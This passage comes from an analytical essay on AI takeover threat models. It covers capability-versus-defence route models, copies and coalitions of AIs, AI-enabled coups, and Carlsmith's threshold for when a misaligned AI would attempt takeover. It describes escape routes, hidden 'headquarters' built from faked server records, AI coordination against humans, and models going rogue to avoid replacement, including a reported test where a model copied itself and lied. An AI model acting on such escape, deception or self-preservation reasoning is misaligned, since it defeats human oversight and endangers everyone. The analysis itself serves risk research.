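| **People harden computer systems** | 85 | 70 | 90 | 70 |
| **They also harden political institutions** | 85 | 85 | 90 | 85 |
| **They then give the AI military command** | 85 | 85 | 55 | 55 |

Hardening computer systems makes the cyberattack route 25 points more difficult but raises the overall level by only 10, because an AI with a capability of 70 can use political influence instead. More spending on computer security would not raise the level further until political institutions were also harder to subvert.

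In the last row, military command gives the AI an advantage of 35 points on the armed forces route. The overall level falls to 55, lower than at the start, although the AI is no more capable and two of the routes are much better defended. To illustrate the power of access, Sotala notes that a person with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war without being unusually intelligent.

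Lowering *q* lowers the level of every route. On the curve above, reducing *q* from 50% to 10% lowers each level by about 11 points, so the starting level would be 49 instead of 60. The curve also approaches 100% as capability increases, which amounts to assuming that enough capability beats any defence. Somebody who doubts this could cap a route's chance of success. If the cap were 40% and *q* were 50%, no AI could be takeover-capable by that route alone.

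### Combining routes and layers

An AI that could try several routes might have a better chance of success than its best single route would give it. If it had five independent routes, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. With *q* at 20%, no single route would be enough, but the AI would be takeover-capable if it could try all five. The lowest route level is then only an upper limit on the true takeover level.

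*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model "disjunctive" when any one of several conditions is enough to cause a disaster. The disaster is then at least as likely as the most likely of those conditions. Sotala applies this reasoning to AI in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*. He agrees with critics that any single, detailed takeover story is suspicious, because every added detail must also be true. But someone who finds a flaw in one story still has to consider the others.

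The 23% figure depends on the routes being independent, but like repeated attempts, they probably would not be. If the AI were bad at hiding its activities, it might fail on all five routes for that reason, and its overall chance might be hardly better than 5%. The highest possible figure is 25%, which would require that no two routes ever worked in the same circumstances.

Several layers of defence on one route have the opposite effect, because the AI has to get past them all. Suppose a cyberattack has to defeat access controls, automatic monitoring and a human reviewer, and has a 30% chance of getting past each. Only 2.7% of attempts (0.3³) get through if the layers fail independently, but 30% do if they always fail together. The layers might fail together if the monitoring system and the reviewer both relied on records that the attacker could alter once it got past the access controls.

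Even a small shared weakness makes the layers much less effective together. Suppose one trick defeats all three layers 10% of the time, each layer fails 30% of the time overall, and the failures are otherwise independent. About 11% of attempts then get through, four times as many as if the layers were fully independent. Adding a layer with the same weakness could never bring the figure below 10%.

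### The single domain theorem

Barten and Martin favour layered defences of this kind, but warn in their "single domain theorem" that the whole defence fails if attackers can beat defenders in one domain and winning in that domain is sufficient for a takeover. The domains they consider include hacking, manipulating people, long-term planning and creating new technology.

The theorem follows because the overall level L is the lowest of the route levels. Suppose an AI's capability c is at least Lₖ, the level needed to take over by route k. Since L is no higher than Lₖ, c is also at least L, so the AI is takeover-capable however well people have defended the other routes.

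The proof is easy because the theorem assumes the most doubtful part, that winning in one domain could be sufficient. A domain is one area of ability or conflict, and a complete route to lasting control may require success in several. The best hacker in the world might still need money, physical machinery and other people's cooperation to hold on to power. Barten and Martin acknowledge that it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in any one domain, though they suggest that making an extraordinarily deadly bioweapon might be enough.

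An AI could also win in a domain without gaining lasting control. Sotala defines a "major strategic advantage" as one sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to society, such as the deaths of ten million people or more. An AI with a biological weapon might have a major advantage but not a decisive one. The model can account for this by splitting a route into winning at first and keeping control afterward. For example, an AI might have a 60% chance of disabling the world's communications but, if it succeeded, only a 10% chance of keeping control while people repaired them. Its chance of taking over by that route would be 6%.

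Defenders also benefit when routes share a step. Suppose an AI must copy itself out of its developer's computers before it can use any of the five routes in the earlier example, and has a 20% chance of doing so. If each route still has a 5% chance overall, it has a 25% chance once the AI has escaped. If the routes are independent after the escape, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.2 × (1 − 0.75⁵), or about 15%, instead of 23%. Halving the chance of escape would also halve the chance of a takeover, without any work on the individual routes.

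A shared step can also raise the takeover level. If an AI needs a capability of 80 to have a chance *q* of escaping, the level for any route that begins with an escape must be at least 80. But the overall level can be lower if another route doesn't require an escape, for example because the AI's owners have released it or put it in charge of a company.

### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

Security agencies have long used a formula that also combines an attacker's strength with a defender's weakness. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of how AI affects global security, states it as

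Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence.

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses they could exploit, and consequence covers the resulting harm. In the route model, the AI's capability is part of the threat, while weak defences and careless grants of access are vulnerabilities. The consequence is always the same, because the model counts only lasting takeovers. The takeover level leaves out intention, so estimating risk also requires a separate judgement about how likely an AI is to attempt a takeover.

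The study uses polio to illustrate the formula. Vaccination campaigns greatly reduced the danger, mainly by making people less vulnerable to the virus, which still exists. Similarly, a world could become safer from an existing AI even if that AI never became weaker.

The multiplication can mislead if it uses average vulnerability, because an AI can choose the weakest route. If a country halves the average weakness of its institutions by improving only those that were already strong, the calculated risk halves, but the AI's best chance of success stays the same. In the example with three routes, raising the armed forces level from 90 to 200 would not change the overall level.

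The Federation of American Scientists also warns that the formula is a rule of thumb, because its three factors affect one another. For example, attackers adapt to new defences, and weak oversight of an AI system could turn the system itself into a threat. The route model has the same limitation. It treats capability and defences as separate quantities, although a capable AI could weaken the defences before its attempt, and progress in AI could strengthen both attackers and defenders. The harm from one attack can also make the next one easier. Sotala suggests a catastrophe could damage institutions and make coordination harder, which might cause another out-of-control AI project to fail even more disastrously.

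### Capability has no single scale

Like the working definition, the model gives each AI one number for its capability, and critics can fairly object that no such number exists. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, predicts that weak AI systems will have "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills". Corsi and colleagues distinguish the breadth of a system's capabilities from their depth. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, has great depth in one narrow area, while a general language model has breadth. Carlsmith also treats capability as one quantity in *AI for AI safety*. A critic in the discussion below the essay called this an obvious oversimplification but a reasonable one for a toy model, and Carlsmith agreed that he had left out the complication for simplicity.

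Sotala argues that an AI doesn't have to be superintelligent in every respect, only in those that matter for a takeover. He calls these "crucial capabilities" and gives social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as examples. An AI with only the capabilities needed for a takeover would be just as able to take over as a superintelligence, and people watching only for general superintelligence might overlook it.

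The model can represent this by giving each AI a score for every relevant ability. Suppose that taking over by cyberattack requires at least 80 in hacking and 20 in persuasion, while taking over by political influence requires at least 80 in persuasion and 20 in hacking. An AI that scores 90 in hacking and 30 in persuasion is takeover-capable, and so is one with those scores reversed, but an AI that scores 60 in both is not. All three average 60, so a single overall score would not show which of them are takeover-capable.

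The combinations of abilities that are sufficient for takeover also depend on the world's defences. If people made cyberattacks harder, so that takeover by hacking required a hacking score of 95, the hacking specialist would no longer be takeover-capable, but the persuasion specialist still would be. A single scale is least reliable when an AI has one outstanding ability and the world is badly defended against it.

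## Single systems, many copies and coalitions

An AI that is brilliant at hacking but too weak in other ways to take over may not have to act alone. A trained model is a file, and whoever has the file can run as many copies as their computers allow. Different models can also work together, or with people. Anyone assessing whether an AI is takeover-capable therefore has to specify whether they mean one copy, many copies or a coalition, since one copy might be far below the takeover level while a million copies together are above it.

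In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith suggests counting several AI systems as one if they come from the same causal lineage, as copies of one model do, and seek a takeover for the sake of very similar "impartial" goals, meaning goals that don't depend on who is pursuing them. A million copies that all want to cover the planet with solar panels would count as one system. If each copy instead wants to keep its own server running, they don't count as one, even if their code is identical, because they may end up competing for electricity.

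### What more copies add

Suppose that n copies each work v times as fast as a human of the same skill, and that a share e of their effort is useful rather than lost to duplicated work and misunderstandings. In a year they do

W = n × v × e

human-years of work. A million copies that work at ten times human speed and waste half their effort would do five million human-years of work a year.

More copies help with some tasks much more than others. A million copies can search a million programs for flaws at once, but a problem that is too hard for one copy may be too hard for all of them. Copies of the same model are also likely to make the same mistakes. Some steps have to happen in order, which limits how much copies can speed up a project. If such steps take up 5% of the time one copy would need, adding copies can make the project at most 20 times as fast, a limit engineers call Amdahl's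 law.

Faster copies can finish a long chain of reasoning sooner, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a future AI that works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed but may have to wait for the physical world or for slower software. Speed also leaves defenders less time. According to Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how small groups could use AI to seize power, an advanced AI might do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At that rate, a government that took a week to agree on its response would give the AI seven months to seven years of thinking time.

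### Karnofsky's copies argument

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky argues that AI systems with only human-level skills could defeat humanity. His argument relies on a rough calculation of how many there might be. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained the model can then run a great many copies. Using a framework from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he imagined an AI, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do.

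1. Training the AI takes about 10³⁰ FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The computing power that went into training could therefore run copies for a total of 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year.

That many copies would be over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their number might reach billions.

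The result depends directly on the first two figures. If the AI cost ten times as much to run, there would be only 30 million copies. Karnofsky chose his figures to represent an early arrival, and he notes that Cotra's central estimates would give more copies.

Critics have doubted whether anyone could put such a workforce to use so quickly. A new drug still has to go through trials, and a new machine needs a factory. Somebody would also have to organise the work, although scientific research may divide up fairly easily and some copies could supervise others. Another objection is that governments would be unlikely to leave so much computing power to one company. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost around $10 trillion, so a state might well be paying, and it might want weapons rather than scientific papers. Rival states might try to sabotage the project. But state control wouldn't clearly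 make a takeover harder, because a state that feared sabotage might put its AI in a guarded bunker with its own power supply, where others would find it difficult to shut down.

More recent estimates of the number of copies vary widely. Amodei expects that the computers used for training could run millions of copies, which fits the cluster size projected for about 2027. A commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* suspects that his number is lower than others because he expects powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to improve chips and build data centres. Forethought calculates that an AI project could run one to ten billion copies by 2030, but only if AI by then needs no more computing power than a human brain to do the same work.

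Karnofsky's argument requires AI copies to rival humanity in numbers, which a few million would not. Speed could make up much of the difference, since three million copies working at 100 times human speed could do as much as 300 million working at human speed, except on tasks that involve waiting.

Under the working definition, the computers that people already let an AI use are part of its access. The copies argument is therefore that, with enough access, human-level skill in each copy is sufficient for a takeover. The argument's weak point is that people could switch off the computers. Karnofsky thinks the copies would need at least one "headquarters", a place where they could run servers and build equipment without interference. Human allies might rent it for them, or the copies might fake their work records so that a company believed its own servers were busy making it money. Once the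 headquarters had enough weapons and allies, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries.

Running only a few copies is not necessarily safe either. If most of the world's computers were not running human-level AI, one escaped copy could hack or rent some of them, earn money and multiply, while looking like a trading firm to outsiders. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who describes such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". In this case, the most important ability is finding enough security holes to escape.

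### Acting together and acting apart

Karnofsky assumed that the AI systems would coordinate, to see what would follow. Carlsmith separates whether systems coordinate from how many there are. He calls a takeover unilateral if a single AI system, as he defines it, disempowers humanity, and multilateral if several different systems do. He calls it coordinated if it results from a joint effort, and uncoordinated if the systems seek power separately.

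| | Coordinated | Uncoordinated |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | Copies with the same goal follow one plan | Copies with the same goal act without a common plan |
| **Multilateral** | Different systems agree to take over together | Different systems each seek power for themselves |

Carlsmith writes at one point that all uncoordinated takeovers are multilateral, which would rule out the top right case. But he also points out that copies with the same goal still have to solve problems of timing and secrecy, and keep their lies consistent. If one copy tells an auditor that a server is idle while another reports that it is busy, they may expose each other. They don't need to divide the winnings, though, and similar memories and habits of thought might help them guess what the others will do.

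A coalition of different systems can be above the takeover level even if every member is below it. Suppose a plan requires a score of 80 in both hacking and persuasion. One AI scores 90 in hacking and 30 in persuasion, and another has those scores reversed. They can carry out the plan only by working together. Members can also combine their access, for example if one works inside a bank and another inside a defence ministry.

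Each new member also adds another way for the plan to fail. If a plan has a 60% chance of success provided nobody betrays it, and each of ten members has an independent 95% chance of staying loyal and undetected, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The plan's overall chance of success is then about 36%. With *q* at 50%, this coalition is below the takeover level, but would be above it if its members could trust one another completely.

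AI systems that don't coordinate have no joint plan that one of them could betray, but they may get in each other's way. Humans could still lose power in a struggle among them. Carlsmith finds it plausible but not clearly true that only a superintelligent AI agent can stop another from having a decisive strategic advantage. If this is true, people who build such agents will depend on the agents' motives, whether the agents cooperate or fight.

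### Would different AI systems take the same side?

Many people hope that if lots of companies and governments have AI, the systems will keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this "balance of power" doesn't help if AI systems have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against them. In that case, the number and resources of AI systems compared with humans are what matter. His conditional claim is right, but the disagreement is mostly about whether AI systems would be willing to coordinate against humans.

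AI systems with different goals might cooperate because humans, who can retrain or switch off any system they control, are an obstacle to all of them. Systems from different companies may also be quite alike, because companies use similar methods and copy what works, and similar systems might find it easier to predict and trust one another. Negotiating is also much easier among a few parties than among millions, and there may be only a few. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, there would be "basically 10 minds" deciding almost everything.

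On the other hand, AIs that face a common obstacle may still have different goals. An AI gains little from a victory that leads to a different future from the one it wants, and it might do better under human rule. Weaker members of a coalition would have to worry that the strongest would keep everything once humans were out of the way, since no court could enforce their agreement. Any member could also inform on the others. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 acted together, but they all came from one developer, so the case is weak evidence about systems with conflicting goals.

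Humans could encourage defection by offering a better deal. If ten AI systems expected equal shares and a 50% chance of success, each could expect on average 5% of what the coalition hoped to win, along with a 50% chance of whatever punishment followed failure. An AI with modest aims might prefer a secure offer of computing power or legal rights, but one that wanted as many resources as possible might think 5% of the world was worth more than anything humans would offer. Any AI that took a deal would have to trust humans to keep their promise after the danger had passed. Karnofsky would welcome a compromise that respected any rights AI systems might have, but he doesn't expect one from systems able to defeat humanity entirely. Deals are therefore most promising while the coalition still has a substantial chance of losing.

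The takeover level leaves out an AI's propensities, including its willingness to cooperate. For a coalition that has already formed, only its members' ability to work together counts. But when one AI needs to recruit others, their goals are part of its circumstances and affect how capable it must be to take over. If humans make the other systems loyal to them, or offer them good enough terms, the recruiter's takeover level rises even though its own capability hasn't changed.

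### Coalitions with humans

Taking power has usually required the help of many people, so people can defend against a takeover by refusing to help. Forethought identifies three ways in which advanced AI could weaken that defence. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone at an AI company could give its systems a secret loyalty, which those systems might pass on to the next generation they helped to build. Or a few people could have sole use of AI's skills in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Forethought has in mind AI that surpasses top human experts in these areas.

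Even then, Forethought argues, the plotters might need only a fraction of the state's forces, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those could stop other forces from intervening. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Plotters often succeed by making victory look inevitable, so that potential opponents stay out of the way. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officers hack the AI adviser that most of the military uses, and it tells everyone at once that the coup has broad support and is already over.

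If this is right, the armed forces route may be easier than a comparison of military strength suggests, because much of the difficulty is in deceiving people rather than defeating them. But past coups are a doubtful guide to what an AI could do by itself. Most coup leaders were insiders whom other officers could imagine obeying, and soldiers might not stand aside for a machine. Forethought also notes that coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A few battalions might achieve nothing in such a country unless AI had replaced many of its soldiers.

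A human ally can provide the familiar face and a great deal of access. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that a president in office during a transition to advanced AI might not need to do much to seize permanent control, because new technologies that could threaten the state fall under executive authority and most of the bureaucracy would help. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. Routes involving only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%, which is lower mainly because the company's own government could see it becoming too powerful and stop it. These figures are partly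 gut estimates and partly the output of a simple model based on other gut estimates, but they illustrate how much an attacker's position can matter.

If the human leaders keep power, the result is a coup rather than an AI takeover. But Forethought warns that plotters could unknowingly rely on misaligned AI that hides its aims, and that the AI might seize power from them after the coup. In that case the AI would need less capability than if it had acted alone, because the plotters would already have given it control of the army.

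### One state before the world

Barten (otto.barten online) titled one of his posts *Maybe We'll Get a State Takeover Before a World Takeover*. A state takeover may need less capability than a world takeover, and with the same access it can't need more, because lasting control of the world includes lasting control of every state in it. An AI therefore can't have a better chance of taking over the world than of ending up in control of any particular state.

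The capability level needed to take over a small state with poor computer security and a divided army could be much lower than the level needed to take over the world. But the AI would then have to hold that state. Other countries might invade, impose a blockade or cut off its supply of chips. Unless the AI could deter them, perhaps with nuclear weapons, lasting control of one state might be almost as hard to achieve as control of the world.

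Reistad, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related claim that stable totalitarianism would require strictly weaker AI than human extinction through misalignment would. He lists pervasive surveillance, autonomous weapons and AI for internal security as the technologies for it. The claim is plausible for a regime that already governs a country, but it concerns keeping control of a state rather than seizing it, and a world takeover need not cause extinction.

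Forethought argues that very rapid AI development might make one country so dominant that whoever seized it could in effect control all the others. The post announcing the study, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, suggests that the best strategy for taking over the world might be to stage a coup first in the United States, or whichever country leads in superhuman AI. But the country with the most useful AI and weapons may also be among the hardest to seize, so the easiest country to seize might be of little help in taking the others.

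If an AI tries to take over a state first, its chance of success is the chance of taking the state multiplied by the chance of then taking the world. If these are 40% and 25%, the result is 10%, which is better than a direct attempt with a 5% chance. But a visible coup would alarm other governments. If their response halved the AI's chance of then taking the world, its overall chance would fall to 5%, the same as for a direct attempt.

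otto.barten doubts that an AI project would get far towards a decisive strategic advantage before its own government intervened. Discussing the case of DARPA, the US military's research agency, he argues that officials would probably notice and take control, and that the agency would probably hand over power voluntarily anyway. He points out that Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not take over either. This makes a coup by a project's leaders less likely, but it leaves the project's AI in the hands of the leading state, and Barten worries about what that would mean for the more than 95% of people who are not American. A misaligned AI in that position would not have to stage a coup at all. It could wait while a lawful government extended its power abroad, and other countries would see an ambitious rival rather than an AI takeover in progress.

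## Takeover attempts before success is likely

The takeover level is a poor guide to when the first attempt will come, because an AI's decision to attack also depends on what it expects to happen if it waits. A misaligned AI might attack at once if it expects its developer to delete it next month, even if it would probably lose, but it has little reason to hurry if it expects its government to win the world for it. The chance of success also starts rising well below the takeover level. In the route model, if the level is 60 when *q* is 50%, an AI with a capability of 45 still has about a 5% chance of success, and few people would call that chance of permanent human disempowerment safe.

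In a later essay, Carlsmith widens his vulnerability condition to include worlds that are safe only because people are actively restricting what AI systems can do. The condition requires only a "non-trivial" chance that the systems would succeed at a takeover without those restrictions, and he thinks the default path to superintelligent AI agents leads to worlds that meet it.

### Easy and non-easy takeovers

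In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith calls a takeover "easy" if the AIs taking part justifiably predict an extremely high probability of success. In *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, he argues that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's classic case for worrying about AI assumes that takeover would be easy in this sense and possible by many paths.

That assumption simplifies an AI's decision, because the AI needn't consider what would happen if it failed. If it has been trained not to lie or kill, it can look for a way to take over that involves nothing it counts as lying or killing. Its decision then depends only on whether it would prefer the world after a takeover, even slightly, to the best it could get otherwise. Many AIs might prefer a takeover, since power is useful for almost any goal.

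Carlsmith illustrates this with Bostrom's example of an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The plan makes sense only if trying to take over has practically no downside. If the attempt had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and the paperclip destroyed, the AI would do better not to try.

The philosopher David Thorstad made a related objection in 2023, quoted by a commenter on Carlsmith's essay. More power would help almost any agent, including a toddler or a toad, get what it wants, but that doesn't mean the agent will try to disempower humanity. Whether it tries depends on what it stands to gain and lose.

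### The five incentive factors

Carlsmith divides those gains and losses into five factors. His later essay applies much the same scheme to an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system to steal $10 million.

| Factor | For an AI considering a takeover | For the employee |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-takeover satisfaction** | How much it values its best alternative to a takeover | How happy she is with her job and salary |
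| **Ambition** | How much it values the situation it would be in after winning | How much she wants $10 million that she would have to spend on the run |
| **Inhibition** | How much it dislikes what it would have to do in order to win | How reluctant she is to lie and steal |
| **Success probability** | Its own estimate of its chance of winning | About 50% |
| **Failed-takeover aversion** | How much it dislikes the outcomes of a failed attempt | How much she wants to avoid getting caught |

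Whether an AI wants to take over depends on the kind of takeover that is possible. Carlsmith points out that someone might like to be handed a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but not want it if they had to reduce it to a nuclear wasteland to get it. An AI may also care about several things, and a takeover could conflict with some of them. He imagines a person who wants to make a paperclip but also wants to spend the week with their family, and who would have to leave home for a month to conquer the world. That person would probably stay home.

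### The attempt threshold

These factors can be combined into a formula if the AI always chooses the option with the highest expected value, meaning the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let V_takeover be the value the AI places on winning, minus whatever it dislikes about getting there, so that this term covers both ambition and inhibition. Let V_fail be the value of a failed attempt and V_benign the value of the best alternative. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth

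p × V_takeover + (1 − p) × V_fail.

The AI will try if this is greater than V_benign. Provided that it prefers winning to failing, this happens when p is greater than

p* = (V_benign − V_fail) / (V_takeover − V_fail).

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100, behaving well at 60 and a failed takeover at 0. Then p* is 0.6, so the AI will attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it then learns that its developer will soon replace it, and the value of behaving well falls to 5, p* falls to 0.05. The AI will now attempt a takeover if it thinks its chance of success is above 5%, even though its abilities and final goals haven't changed.

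The other factors also move the threshold. If the first AI valued failure at −100, p* would be 160/200, or 0.8. If failure were worth 0 but the AI's dislike of the necessary lying lowered the value of winning by 30 points, p* would be 60/70, or about 0.86. If its inhibitions lowered that value by 50 points, winning would be worth less than behaving well, and the AI wouldn't try even if it were certain to succeed.

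The formula also shows why how bad failure would be matters little when takeover is easy. At a 99% chance of success, lowering the value of failure from 0 to −100 reduces the expected value of an attempt from 99 to 98. At a 50% chance, the same change reduces it from 50 to 0.

Unlike *q*, which people choose, the threshold p* depends on the AI's goals and circumstances. An AI whose p* is lower than *q* may attempt a takeover before it is takeover-capable. If the takeover capability level is 60 and *q* is 50%, the AI that expects replacement would try once its capability reached about 45, while the more contented one would wait until about 62.

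### Models that expect replacement

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, suggested to the philosopher Toby Ord that an AI model with unusual goals may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance" of beating humanity. Developers replace their models every few months, so a more powerful model with different goals will soon take its place. People had previously assumed that a misaligned AI would wait until it was sure of winning, perhaps until somebody put it in charge of the armed forces. Ord agreed with Wiblin and added that the older argument assumed an AI could wait for a long time and remain the same coherent entity. Other writers have credited Wiblin's remark to Ord.

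The calculation can also include the option of waiting. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 100 and every other outcome at 0, and will have a 90% chance of success later if it behaves well for now. If it is certain to survive unchanged until then, waiting has an expected value of 90, so it will attempt a takeover now only if its current chance of success is above 90%. If its chance of surviving unchanged is only 10%, waiting has an expected value of 9, and the threshold falls to 9%.

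The threshold falls further if failure is hardly worse for the AI than what will happen anyway. An AI that expects deletion whether or not it rebels might value behaving well at 5 and failing at 4, which makes p* about 1%. Wiblin imagined a model attacking with a one-in-10,000 chance of success, which would require failing to be almost exactly as bad for it as behaving well.

The argument is much weaker if successive models have similar goals. A model that expected its successor to share its goals would lose little by being replaced, and could leave the takeover attempt to a more capable model. Wiblin's version assumes that a misaligned model's goals are more or less random. If a company's training methods tend to produce the same flaw in each model, a misaligned model would do better to wait.

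This reasoning helps explain why an AI might attempt the "blitz" that Barten and Martin describe. An attack from inside the laboratory would probably fail, but the AI might never get a better chance. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes a test in which a model learned that it would be replaced, tried to copy itself to another server and then lied about it. The situation was staged, and trying to survive is very different from trying to take over the world.

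Ord also thinks some early attempts might be much smaller. A system that knows it will disappear in a couple of weeks might take over the laboratory for that time and give itself high rewards. He is unsure how people would react to a failed attempt. They would learn that the AI had tried to escape, but also that they had caught it, and might conclude that their safeguards always work. A clumsy attempt might seem endearing, like a toddler trying to deceive a parent.

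### Why defences work twice

A takeover happens only if an AI tries and succeeds. Carlsmith notes in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* that defences can make both less likely, since they make an attempt more likely to fail and an AI that expects to fail is less likely to try.

Suppose people don't know an AI's threshold, p*, and consider every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If its chance of success is 40%, there is a 40% chance that its threshold is low enough for it to try, so the overall chance of a takeover is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. Defences that halve its chance of success to 20% reduce the overall chance by three quarters, to 4%.

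The second effect, deterrence, depends on the AI knowing about the defences. A secret monitoring system might catch an AI but can't deter it, unless the AI suspects that such systems exist. Deterrence also fails if the AI's threshold is very low. If p* is 5%, cutting the chance of success from 20% to 10% makes the attempt more likely to fail but doesn't prevent it.

Some defences could provoke a takeover attempt by making the AI's alternatives worse. Suppose an AI would attempt a takeover only if its chance of success were at least 40%. Its chance is 30%, so it doesn't try. Its developer then imposes tighter restrictions, which reduce its chance of success to 20% but also leave it with so little to gain from behaving well that its threshold falls to 10%. The AI now tries, and the risk of a takeover rises from zero to 20%.

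Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which shapes what an AI can do and what would happen if it did, from "motivation control", which shapes what it wants. He thinks researchers focus too much on the extremes, such as an AI that people could trust with any amount of power, or security that would hold however bad an AI's motives were. Societies combine the two kinds of control to prevent crime, for example by making theft difficult and teaching children that it is wrong. In the formula, moderate inhibitions and moderately good security can together prevent an attempt that neither would prevent alone, but not if takeover is easy.

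### Assumptions behind the threshold

Carlsmith assumes that an AI's estimate of its chances is reasonably accurate. If it isn't, the AI may attack much too early. An AI that requires a 60% chance of success, but has a true chance of 10%, will still try if it believes its chance is 70%. When many AIs are in a similar position, those that overestimate their chances are the most likely to act, so the first attempts may well have poor odds. That would give people some warning, though even an attempt with poor odds could do great harm, and an AI that underestimated its chances would give no warning.

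The formula also assumes that the AI reasons about expected value. Carlsmith says this is "very far from obvious", though he adopts it because the classic arguments do. An AI might instead follow absolute rules, or its behaviour might not result from planning even if it is able to plan. It might never consider a takeover, just as a person asked to fetch coffee doesn't first consider conquering the world. One commenter suggests that developers could encourage this by consistently giving low rewards in training to systems that consider taking over.

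The formula still applies to a risk-averse AI, but risk aversion changes the values that go into it. Suppose an AI could lawfully obtain a quarter of the resources that a takeover would give it, and would get nothing if a takeover attempt failed. Then p* is 25% if the AI values resources in proportion to their quantity, but 50% if their value to it rises only with the square root of the quantity.

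Lastly, the AI has to care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. An AI that cares only about finishing a coding task in the next ten minutes has no time to seize power and use it. Carlsmith considers this a weak point in the classic arguments, since many useful tasks are short. But companies also want AI that can manage a pension fund or help a business grow over five years, and training might produce longer-term concerns that nobody intended. An AI could also begin a takeover without aiming at one, if it first sought only a little more freedom or a better chance of survival.

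### Trade instead of war

How soon an AI would try to take over depends heavily on how much it values the benign alternative. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks this value is very close to zero, because he expects almost no overlap between an AI's values and those of humans. He also warns that an AI might choose plans that only look benign while improving its odds of success.

In a July 2024 comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI with quite different values could do well under human law. An AI that wanted paperclips could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy a "gargantuan number" of paperclips. Barnett argues that a war would be costly and risky, and that other AIs, including misaligned ones whose goals the takeover would frustrate, would have reason to fight back. He expects future wars of conquest,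 if there are any, to have humans and AIs on both sides. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he also predicts that unaligned AIs will generally join the existing economy instead of overthrowing it.

One reply was that these costs mean takeover isn't easy. Barnett answered that a takeover could be easy and still not be worthwhile. Under the formula, if an AI would get 90 from trade but only 85 from winning, because of what the fighting would destroy, it should choose trade even if it were certain to win. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, placed the argument under non-takeover satisfaction.

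Barnett also argued from history that if agents with different values generally tried to conquer one another, there should have been far more attempts than there have been. Erich Grunewald replied that Neanderthals could have made the same argument about modern humans. Violence harmed both sides, and modern humans also fought among themselves, but Neanderthals still died out, largely because of human activity. Barnett accepted that a more intelligent population sometimes displaces another, but denied that this shows it will do so by default.

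Neither precedent is conclusive. Most people who live peacefully with strangers couldn't conquer them, so their restraint is weak evidence about an AI that could conquer humans. Neanderthals had no courts or contracts that might have made trade more attractive. Barnett's argument is most convincing while a takeover would still be difficult and humans have things that AIs want to buy.

Another commenter objected that a takeover needn't be violent or unlawful. AIs might spread an ideology that led people to submit to them, or lobby for laws that let robot factories make the planet uninhabitable. Barnett replied that his argument doesn't cover takeovers in which people voluntarily hand over control, and that he is much less alarmed by AIs peacefully accumulating most of the world's wealth. Cotton-Barratt worried that AIs in that position might decide that humans used too many resources, and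 lawfully reduce people's rights and numbers. An AI that had planned this from the start would have used trade to carry out a slow, lawful takeover.

Barnett's argument also requires AIs to have a peaceful alternative to takeover, and they don't have one yet. AI systems can't own property or keep their earnings, and a model that its developer will replace within months has no time to get rich. Even if he is right about how AIs would behave with secure legal rights, a misaligned model without those rights might still attempt a takeover that has a small chance of success.

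## Can defences keep pace with stronger AI?

Whether AI systems stay below the takeover level depends on how fast the level rises as well as how fast the systems improve. Let C be the capability of the frontier and L the takeover level, both measured in the points of the route model. If the frontier gains g_C points a year and the level gains g_L, they meet after

T = (L − C) / (g_C − g_L) years.

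Suppose the takeover level is 30 points above the most capable AI, and AI gains 15 points a year. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. AI would reach the level in two years if the level stayed still, and in three if it rose 5 points a year. If the level rose 15 or more points a year, AI would never reach it. The level could also fall, for instance if governments put AI in charge of more weapons. If it fell 5 points a year, AI would reach it in 18 months.

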